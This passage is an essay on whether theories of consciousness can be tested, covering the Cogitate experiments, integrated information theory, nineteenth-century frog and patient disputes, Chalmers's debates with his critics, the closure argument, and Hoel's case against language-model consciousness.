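Cogitate is one of several collaborations that the same charity has funded. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that only Cogitate had published results. According to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*, the consortium was by then analysing a second large experiment on the same two theories.

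*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of both theories in monkeys and mice. Working with animals lets experimenters record from individual neurons, which Cogitate did not do in people, but it also requires them to decide what a mouse is conscious of.

A collaboration called Intrepid compares integrated information theory with theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes one of its experiments. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. According to integrated information theory, how large a region of space looks depends on how the neurons that represent it are connected, even if those neurons aren't firing. If the connections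 are different around the blind spot, space there should look distorted. According to the protocol, the results will be more informative about integrated information theory than about its rivals. But the experiment tests a prediction that few other theories would make.

### Is integrated information theory testable?

In September 2023, after Cogitate's first results attracted press coverage, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the claims the experiment tested about brain areas do not follow from the theory's central ideas. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree, saying that the core of either theory is difficult to test directly. Supporters of global workspace theory could also drop its claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the idea of broadcasting.

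The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. A group of critics argued again that the theory is unscientific. Tononi and colleagues replied that the real disagreement was between two paradigms, one that treats consciousness as a kind of computation and their own, which starts from experience. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth urged both sides to move beyond such labels.

Seth also contributed to a more technical assessment, *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026). The paper is sympathetic to the theory but finds that the theory's central measure, Φ, is not well defined for real physical systems, and that nobody has calculated it for one.

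According to the theory, finding out whether a piece of matter is conscious requires calculating how much information its present state carries about its past and future states beyond what its parts carry separately. This means trying every way of dividing it up, and even ten components can be grouped in more than 115,000 ways. The piece is conscious only if it scores higher than every other piece that overlaps with it, so the calculation has to be repeated for all of those. The result also depends on what counts as a component, how long a time step lasts and which differences count as different states. The theory uses whichever choices give the highest value, so one has to try those as well. Finally, the formulas assume separate components, whereas fundamental physics describes the world in terms of continuous fields.

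Researchers have therefore measured only what Barrett and colleagues call proxies. A proxy such as the perturbational complexity index reflects the same general idea as Φ but, unlike an approximation, would not get closer to Φ's true value with better data. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a "weak" version of the theory from a "strong" one, much as Michel and Lau did, and they think the index's success does little to test the strong one.

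People can work out some consequences of the strong theory without calculating Φ. In a flat grid of connected neurons, splitting a group of neighbours in two always cuts a connection, whereas a group made up of two separate patches can be split without cutting any. According to the theory, only the connected groups contribute to experience. These groups overlap in the same pattern as the regions we can pick out in our visual field, and the theory's supporters think this explains why space feels extended. The blind-spot experiment is based on this reasoning.

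Calling the theory "untestable" is therefore too strong, but the critics are right that its boldest claims cannot be tested. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the theory implies a large enough set of inactive logic gates could be conscious to any degree. He meant this as a refutation, but Tononi accepted the conclusion and kept the theory. No experiment could show that either of them was wrong.

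### Two disputes from the nineteenth century

Michel (2019), in *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, argues that researchers were already stuck on two of the same questions 150 years ago: whether people experience more than they can report, and which parts of the nervous system produce experience. The youth of the field may therefore not explain these disagreements.

The first is now called the overflow debate, because Ned Block and others hold that experience "overflows" what people can access. Their best-known evidence comes from a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. People felt that they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. When a tone played after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to report, they could name about three letters from that row, whichever it was. So they must briefly have had information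 about at least nine letters. Block infers that they experienced nearly all of them. His opponents reply, as Phillips did about the tilted rectangles, that the extra letters may have been stored unconsciously.

Newer experiments have met the same objection. In one, people named letters from one row of a coloured display and could say whether the colours in the other rows were varied. In another, by Amir and colleagues, a background noise played while people answered questions about what they were experiencing, and they reported it only after it stopped. Block's supporters say that these people had consciously heard the noise all along. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues point out that unconscious processing could explain both results equally well.

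George Henry Lewes made a similar case in 1879. You are usually unaware of your fingertips and toes, but a moment's attention gives you a vivid sensation of them. Lewes argued that attention could not create a sensation from nothing, so the sensation must have been there already. Harald Höffding answered that attention might instead make an unconscious impression conscious, as when we realise only later what someone said to us while our mind was elsewhere. Unlike Block, who accepts unconscious perception, Lewes wanted to avoid admitting it.

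The dispute about the nervous system began with experiments on decapitated frogs, from which Eduard Pflüger concluded in 1853 that the spinal cord is conscious. If an experimenter puts a drop of acid on such a frog's thigh, the frog wipes the spot with the foot on that side. If the experimenter cuts off that foot and applies the acid again, the frog tries with the stump, fails, seems to hesitate, and then uses the other foot. Friedrich Goltz later described a brainless frog that met an upturned jar while swimming to the surface, then swam back down, out from under the jar and up again.

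Most physiologists at the time took flexible behaviour in unusual situations as a sign of consciousness, and Pflüger only applied this rule consistently. His opponents pointed out that people do many complicated things unconsciously, such as moving their eyes. Goltz found that brainless frogs sat still in water as he slowly heated it, which suggested that they felt no pain. But Michael Foster reported that the frog pulled its leg out if only the leg was in the water. Lewes concluded that heating the whole animal had disabled the spinal cord's reflexes, and that at most the frog had lost its sense of temperature.

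David Ferrier then turned to human patients, who could say what they felt. In some, disease had cut the connections between the cortex and the lower parts of the brain. They felt no touch on the opposite side of the body, however hard they tried. Signals still reached the lower centres, so Ferrier concluded that these centres are not conscious and that sensation requires the cortex. But Moritz Schiff had already suggested that cutting such connections might split consciousness in two. The patient who was speaking would feel nothing, while a second consciousness in the lower centres would feel the touch but be unable to say so.

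By the end of the century most physiologists had rejected the idea that the spinal cord is conscious, although Michel finds that nobody had produced a decisive argument against it. This change makes the history a little less bleak than he suggests. The other two positions of the time do have modern counterparts. Bjorn Merker argues that structures beneath the cortex are enough for consciousness, while other researchers insist that it requires the cortex or a particular part of it.

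### Why theories survive bad results

Michel's explanation is underdetermination, the problem Maxwell's bell-ringers had when they could not work out from their ropes which machinery was above the ceiling. A prediction relies on background assumptions as well as the theory, so when it fails, researchers can give up an assumption and keep the theory.

When consciousness researchers give up an assumption, it is often what Michel calls a detection rule, which connects something observable with the presence or absence of experience. Ferrier relied on the rule that people who say they feel nothing are right. Schiff rejected the rule for these patients and kept his theory.

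Physicists can make the same move, but they usually have to give up more to do it. If a theory predicts that an object is at 20°C and a thermometer reads 18, a physicist can blame the thermometer. But if many different thermometers read 18, blaming them all would undermine a great deal of other science. Consciousness researchers can reject a detection rule more easily, because they already disagree about which rules to trust and little else depends on them. Proving that a rule is reliable would make it harder to reject, but they can't easily do that, since they would need another detection rule to test it.

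Michel accepts that there is some agreement. Hardly anyone doubts a healthy adult who says "I saw it". The disputed rules mostly concern what to conclude when someone denies an experience or cannot report at all, which are the cases the theories disagree about.

This diagnosis fits the frogs and the overflow debate better than it fits Cogitate. In Cogitate, both camps agreed that participants had seen the pictures, so no detection rule was in dispute. They could still protect their theories by questioning the electrodes, the frequencies or the role of a brain area. Better detection rules would remove only part of the problem, because a theory also has to make clear enough predictions about what the brain should do.

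Another problem is that theorists may be explaining different things. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues cite a review that found at least 29 theories published or discussed between 2007 and 2017, each with its own working definition of consciousness.

### Judging theories over time

Ferrante and colleagues took their approach from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought it reasonable for scientists to protect a theory from a result that counts against it. He described a research programme as having a core that its supporters keep and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust. He judged the adjustments by whether they led to new predictions that turned out to be true.

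Astronomers twice kept Newton's theory when a planet strayed from its calculated path, by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. For Uranus, they looked where they had calculated the unknown planet would be and found Neptune in 1846. For Mercury, they supposed that the planet was near the Sun, but they never found it. By this standard, the eye-movement explanation for the missing synchrony is reasonable but still has to be tested. Schiff's second consciousness is more like Lorentz's ether of 1904, because nobody could say what observation would count against it.

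Lakatos does not say how long to wait before giving up on a struggling theory, so its supporters can always hope that it will recover. A series of Cogitate-sized experiments might take decades.

Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, proposes collecting the evidence offered for each theory, checking whether it supports that theory, and comparing the totals using a method inspired by Bayesian statistics. The Intrepid collaboration plans a Bayesian comparison based on predictions that the theorists register in advance.

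Ferrier's patients show what such a calculation can do. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the lower centres are conscious and that they are not. If they are not, the patient will certainly report no touch. If they are, the chance of hearing "I feel nothing" depends on how far one trusts reports in such cases:

| Chance that a patient would report a sensation in the lower centres | Probability that the lower centres are conscious, after the patient reports nothing |
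|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 0% (Schiff's view) | 50% |

The calculation identifies what Ferrier and Schiff disagreed about, and it shows that someone who shares Schiff's view can rationally ignore the patient. But it can't determine which row they should use. Testing a hundred more patients would not help either, because if reports miss sensations in the lower centres, they miss them in every patient. Ferrier and Schiff would need evidence that relies on a different detection rule, much as Pouillet's thermocouple did not rely on the expansion of alcohol.

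Some researchers question whether the field needs to choose a theory at all. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues consider several ways of studying consciousness without one, and find them promising but mostly underdeveloped. Research on weak integrated information theory already does this in part, because researchers look for explanations that hold in particular circumstances and make no universal claim about consciousness. Anaesthetists could benefit from a law that predicted when patients lose consciousness even if it applied only to human brains, just as instrument makers could use the steam point while investigators still disagreed about why water boils.

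Doing without a general theory is harder when the question is whether something very different from us is conscious. Markers found in humans may not apply to a machine or, though this is less of a worry, to an octopus. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues think we can find out whether machines are conscious only by understanding how consciousness arises in humans, which again requires choosing between theories. Local laws could therefore be enough for anaesthetists but leave unsettled many of the cases for which people wanted a theory.

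## Whether consciousness is too unlike heat and light

Even a local law of consciousness, such as one that predicted when anaesthetised patients lose it, would have to connect brain activity, which anyone can record, with experience, which only the patient has. People disagree about whether physics has ever done anything comparable. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* describes how property dualists and materialists both cite nineteenth-century physics. Property dualists think experience is a feature of the world beyond its physical features, and they cite electromagnetism, which physicists had to accept as something new. Materialists think experience is nothing more than brain activity, and they cite temperature, which turned out to be the average energy of moving molecules.

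### Electromagnetism as something new

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, gives the best-known version of the dualist comparison. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Physical theories explain how things are built and what they do.
2. An explanation of everything the brain does would still leave the hard problem unsolved.
3. So physics as it stands cannot explain experience.
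4. When nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, they added charge and electromagnetic forces to the basic contents of the world.
5. Researchers should likewise treat experience as basic, and look for laws that connect it with physical processes.

The fourth premise is right about how things turned out, but it doesn't describe Maxwell, whom Chalmers names, because Maxwell believed in a material ether. Physicists later stopped looking for a mechanical explanation, although nobody had proved that one was impossible. The history supports the more modest conclusion that a science can treat something as basic and do well without first proving that nothing more basic explains it.

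A more serious difference is that electromagnetic forces move things, so adding them to physics changed what physicists expected to observe. Hertz, for example, could look for sparks in a loop of wire. Chalmers's laws would specify which physical processes come with experience, but he writes that they "will not interfere with physical laws", so every neuron would fire exactly as it would without them. He accepts that this rules out conclusive public tests and that theories of consciousness will always be more speculative than other theories. He would judge them partly by their simplicity and partly by how well they fit what each of us knows from our own experience.

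### A critic who misunderstands light

Paul Churchland's "The Rediscovery of Light" (1996) uses the same period of physics against arguments like this one. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, describes its imaginary critic, who insists that electromagnetic waves leave out light's "luminescence". The critic points out that a blind scientist could know all the physics of light and still not know what light is like. The critic also imagines a universe with the same physics as ours in which everything is dark. Churchland's argument is then:

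1. The critic's arguments have the same form as the arguments that experience is more than brain activity.
2. The critic is wrong, because light is electromagnetic waves.
3. So arguments of this form can seem convincing when their conclusion is false.
4. So they don't show that experience is more than brain activity.

Chalmers replies that the critic's arguments are plausible only because they are implicitly about experience. The blind scientist lacks the experience of seeing, and the dark universe makes sense only as one in which the same waves travel but nobody sees anything. If "luminescence" means something other than that experience, there is no reason to believe in it. Physicists could reasonably explain the waves and leave the experience of seeing for later, but a theory of consciousness has to explain that experience.

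This seems right about the example, but Chalmers's wider case depends on an assumption that some materialists reject. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that once we have explained what the brain does, including people's reactions and reports, there is nothing left to explain. Chalmers admits that his arguments assume there is something further. He thinks that most people find this obvious and that Dennett has given no good reason to deny it.

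Physicists were right to identify light with electromagnetic waves, as Churchland's argument requires. But there is little sign in the historical record of critics who resisted the identification for the reasons Churchland imagines. Physicists also had good evidence for it, such as the match between the speed calculated from electrical measurements and the measured speed of light.

Some materialists think correlations would be enough to justify a similar identification for consciousness. On their view, if a certain brain process always accompanied a certain experience, the best hypothesis would be that they were the same thing. Chalmers objects that there should be "no identification without explanation". Biologists could identify genes with DNA because they could show that DNA does what genes do, which is to store and pass on inherited characteristics. If nobody can show in the same way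 why a brain process should be an experience, the identity is a brute fact, much like one of the basic laws that Chalmers proposes. This is less of a problem for researchers who are only looking for laws than for those who want a full theory, since the same correlations would support either view.

Patricia Churchland makes a similar comparison with heat. Chalmers answers that heat expands metals, starts fires, passes from one thing to another and feels hot, and that physics explains all of these except the feeling. This exception matters for measurement. When the same water felt warmer to one hand than to the other, people could disregard the sensations and still have something to measure, because heat also makes mercury expand. Someone measuring pain can't disregard how it feels, because the feeling is what they want to measure.

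### "Ether of the mind"

The neurologist Steven Novella turns the history of physics directly against Chalmers. In NeuroLogica Blog's *Ether of the Mind* (2008), he calls Chalmers's new law of nature an ether and finds it just as unnecessary. His argument is roughly:

1. Physicists invoked the ether, which nobody could observe, to rescue classical physics from awkward observations.
2. They turned out not to need it.
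3. Nobody can observe Chalmers's law either, and what the brain does already accounts for everything we observe about consciousness.
4. So we probably don't need the law.

Novella suggests that carrying out all the functions of consciousness might simply be consciousness. As evidence, he notes that dreaming and drunkenness change what the brain does and what people experience at the same time. He admits that he knows of no reason why Chalmers must be wrong.

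Chalmers had already answered a similar charge about the "vital spirit", which some biologists once proposed to explain how living things grow and reproduce. Because the spirit was proposed as an explanation, they could drop it once chemistry explained the same things. Chalmers argued that experience is different because it is what needs explaining. This is a good defence of experience but not of the law, which he does propose as an explanation.

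Chalmers has a better defence, which is that Novella also needs a principle connecting brain functions with experience. "Carrying out the functions is consciousness" is such a principle, and no brain scan could reveal it. Dreams and drunkenness don't support Novella's principle over Chalmers's, because Chalmers also thinks experience depends on brain processes and would expect the two to change together.

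Novella's comparison assumes that the ether was an unnecessary idea added to rescue a theory. That is an unfair description of the ether that helped Maxwell find his equations, but it fits Lorentz's 1904 version, which no measurement could count against. This similarity should worry Chalmers, because his law would not change the result of any measurement either.

But a law connecting brain activity with experience is more like one of Maxwell's equations than like the ether he thought underlay them. The ether's nearest counterpart would be a view about what underlies such a law, for example that experience is a basic feature of the world, or that it is really brain activity. Dualists and materialists both hold such views, and researchers might eventually find they need neither.

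### The argument from physical closure

Chalmers and most of his materialist opponents agree on physical closure, the assumption that physical causes and laws alone settle every physical event. Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that this assumption would make it impossible to test theories of consciousness against each other:

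1. A measurement has a result only if something stores or transmits it, such as a hard disk, ink on paper or sound waves.
2. Physical events settle what the record contains. Two copies of a disk can't hold different data unless some part of one is magnetised differently.
3. A theory that respects closure changes nothing in what natural science implies about physical events.
4. So any two such theories imply the same records in every experiment.
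5. So no experiment can tell them apart.

Let *P* be all the physical events and *D*(*P*) the data they leave behind. The same *P* can't leave two different sets of data, so if both theories accept *P*, both imply *D*(*P*).

Reports are physical records too, whether people speak or press a button. Suppose a faint picture sets off local loops in someone's visual cortex, but the brain does not broadcast the information, and the person says "I saw nothing". Recurrent processing theory and global workspace theory can agree on all of this and still disagree about what the person experienced:

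| | Local loops | Broadcast | Report | Experience of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | Yes | No | "I saw nothing" | Yes |
| Global workspace theory | Yes | No | "I saw nothing" | No |

A hard disk can store the contents of the first three columns but not the last.

A researcher could scan her own brain and compare the recording with her experience. Chalmers regards our own experience as a rich source of data. But other people could learn her conclusion only from what she said or wrote, and closure implies that she would produce the same words whichever theory was true.

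The Cogitate experiment doesn't refute Kleiner and Hartmann's argument. Its two theories predicted different recordings, whereas the argument compares theories that agree on every physical event, and nobody yet knows all the physical events in a brain. The failed prediction of a second ignition, for example, relied on a law that experience goes with ignition and an assumption that people notice the picture disappearing. At least one of the two must be wrong. Experiments can therefore test a law of consciousness, but only together with an assumption about what people experienced.

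Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is "unscientific" and that researchers must give it up. They want theories to explain how experience comes to determine what people report, even if this means changing the scientific account of the brain. A theory in which experience alters how neurons fire would predict different records, but nobody has found such an effect. If someone did, physicists would probably add the new influence to physics, as they added electromagnetic forces. Theorists could then agree on all the events in this enlarged physics and still disagree about which of them come with experience.

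### Why temperature is different

Kleiner and Hartmann explain in a footnote why the argument doesn't rule out testing theories of temperature, even though thermometer readings are also physical records. Temperature already has a large-scale theory, thermodynamics, which people can test without mentioning molecules. A molecular account of what temperature is has to fit that theory.

For example, suppose someone claims that the temperature of a gas is the average speed of its atoms rather than their average kinetic energy. We could put helium in contact with argon, whose atoms are ten times as heavy, and make the average speed the same in both. On this account the two gases have the same temperature, so by thermodynamics no heat should flow between them. But the argon atoms have ten times as much kinetic energy on average, so heat flows from the argon to the helium. We could therefore discover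 that the account is wrong even if everyone agreed about how each atom was moving.

Kleiner and Hartmann add that temperature appears in the formulas physicists use to describe how molecules behave on average, so a different account of temperature would imply that molecules behave differently. Theories of consciousness that respect closure imply no such difference in how neurons behave.

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, give a less convincing reason for treating temperature differently. They say that physicists have two independent sources of data, one about the molecules and the other from a thermometer, whereas a brain's physical state determines both the brain recordings and the reports. But the molecules in the water and in the thermometer also determine the thermometer's reading.

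Thermodynamics gives the better explanation because it defines a role for temperature, such as determining which way heat flows, and people can check whether a proposed quantity fills that role. If a quantity does everything thermodynamics requires of temperature, it makes little sense to ask whether it is really temperature. Consciousness science has no accepted theory of this kind. Even if researchers agreed that experience is whatever lets people report what they see, Chalmers would say that one can still sensibly ask why the process that does this comes with any experience.

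### Two tollbooths

Kleiner and Hoel argue that theories of consciousness face a dilemma because of how researchers test them. Researchers apply a theory to data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, to predict what the system experiences. They also infer what it experiences from its reports or other behaviour. If the prediction and the inference disagree, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

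A tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters illustrates the dilemma. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, use this example to show that two machines can behave identically but work differently inside. The table gives a simple version, in which each circuit keeps count with three binary digits:

| Quarters received | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
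|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 011 | 010 |
| 3 | 010 | 011 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 | 111 | 101 |
| 6 | 101 | 110 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The eighth quarter returns both circuits to 000, which lifts the barrier. In the first circuit, the digits all influence one another, while in the second, influence runs only from right to left. There, the last digit changes with every quarter, the middle digit changes if the last one was 1, and the first digit changes if both of the others were 1.

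According to integrated information theory, Φ is zero when influence between the parts runs only one way, so the second circuit experiences nothing. The first can have a Φ above zero and therefore a little experience. Both circuits use three digits, so the difference doesn't come from size. Hanson and Walker's *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes a system like the second circuit as a new kind of philosophical zombie, something that behaves like a conscious being but has no experience.

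Suppose an experimenter treats lifting the barrier as a report. Both booths lift it after the same number of coins, so she must infer the same thing about both. If she infers that both have experiences, the theory is wrong about the second booth, and if she infers that neither does, it is wrong about the first.

Kleiner and Hoel prove a general version of this. If a system's internal workings can vary freely while its reports stay the same, then for every possible report there is some system about which the theory and the experimenter disagree. So either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. This is also a problem for other theories, such as global workspace theory, because a computer program might give the same answers as a person without having anything like a global workspace.

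A theorist could avoid all such disagreements by predicting experience from behaviour. On this theory, any booth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters is aware of the coins. But the experimenter also infers awareness from the barrier, so the prediction and the inference can never disagree, and no result could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think this is a problem for behaviourism and arguably for versions of global workspace theory that equate consciousness with whatever people can report. The neural version in Cogitate doesn't have this problem, because it predicted brain activity that failed to appear.

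Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a change in the digits need not change a theory's prediction. Both booths go through eight states in the same order, so a theory based only on this pattern makes the same prediction for both. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, answers that such a theory becomes untestable because its predictions now follow behaviour. That doesn't follow, because two systems can behave identically while going through different patterns of states, as when two programs sort the same list by different methods. But if a theory predicts that only one of the programs is conscious, their identical output still gives an experimenter no reason to accept that prediction, so Ganesh's reply doesn't remove the dilemma for theories of this kind.

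Hoel also applies the dilemma to language models whose connections no longer change after training. In principle, a much simpler network or an enormous table listing a response to every possible input could give the same answers. Hoel argues that only an untestable theory could count the table as conscious. A theory that counted the model but not the table would conflict with the inferences of an experimenter who relied on their identical answers. He therefore concludes that no testable theory can count the model as conscious. He thinks a theory in which experience requires continual learning could escape the dilemma in humans, because a fixed table can't replace a system that changes with everything that happens to it.

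The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the same answers are equally good evidence in both cases. Someone who learned that a machine was looking up its answers in a table would have good reason to stop treating them as reports of experience, without concluding anything about other systems that gave the same answers.

### Whether trust in reports can be justified

If researchers accept a link between reports and experience, they can test theories again. For example, if we accept that a healthy, attentive adult who says "I saw nothing" is right, then recurrent processing theory makes a false prediction about the person whose brain showed local loops without broadcasting, and global workspace theory makes a true one. A link that only usually holds would also help, but a single mismatch between prediction and report would then be weaker evidence against a theory.

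Kleiner and Hoel consider limiting the link to humans, so that nothing a tollbooth or computer did would count against a theory. They reject this because it would mean ignoring an animal that behaved as if in pain whenever a theory implied it felt nothing. They also expect that a human brain's internal activity can vary while the person's reports stay the same, especially if experimenters stimulate the brain.

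The first objection is fair against a rule that counts only human reports, but researchers don't have to choose between that rule and trusting every system equally. In a room at 20°C, a painted thermometer that always shows 20°C gives the same reading as a working one, but it isn't evidence about the room because its reading doesn't depend on the temperature. Researchers can likewise ask how a report came about before they rely on it.

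Kleiner and Hoel mention a possible middle way between their two extremes, lenient dependency, in which inferences and predictions partly depend on each other. They knew of no theory or testing method with this feature. Checking how reports come about seems to be a step towards it, since the experimenter would then also use some facts about the inside of the system.

Supporters of rival theories must be able to accept those facts. Researchers can reasonably disregard a report because the person misunderstood the instructions or was half asleep. But if supporters of integrated information theory disregarded the second tollbooth because its Φ was zero, they would be using the theory to defend the theory. Restricting the link to acceptable cases also doesn't answer Kleiner and Hoel's second objection. If stimulation changed the brain activity that a theory identified with an experience while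 the person's report stayed the same, researchers would have to decide whether the theory was wrong or the person had failed to notice a change.

It is harder to justify the link between reports and experience. One reason to accept it is that the word "conscious" gets its meaning from clear examples, so someone who doubted every report of an obvious pain would have very little idea what the word applied to. People can also compare their own reports with their own experience, and reasonably assume that others are similar. But these reasons mainly support the link in clear cases, and don't settle whether the absent-minded driver experienced the road.

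The link would be better justified if experiences caused reports, as hot water causes the mercury in a thermometer to rise. A materialist can say that they do without giving up closure, because if a pain is a brain process, it can affect what someone says like any other brain process. Kleiner and Hoel leave this possibility out of their model, in which only a system's physical state, not its experience, determines the data. But a materialist who knew that pain causes reports would still not know which brain process is the pain. Signals pass through many stages between an injured foot and the words "that hurts", and these could include both local loops and broadcasting.

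Someone who thinks that experience is non-physical and that physics is closed can't justify the link in this way, because on those views people would say "that hurts" whether or not they felt anything. Chalmers would have to treat the connection between reports and experience as one of the laws he is looking for, and support it with his own experience and the simplicity of supposing that similar brains have similar experiences. That is a reasonable basis for believing other people who say they are in pain, but a much weaker one for deciding what an octopus feels.
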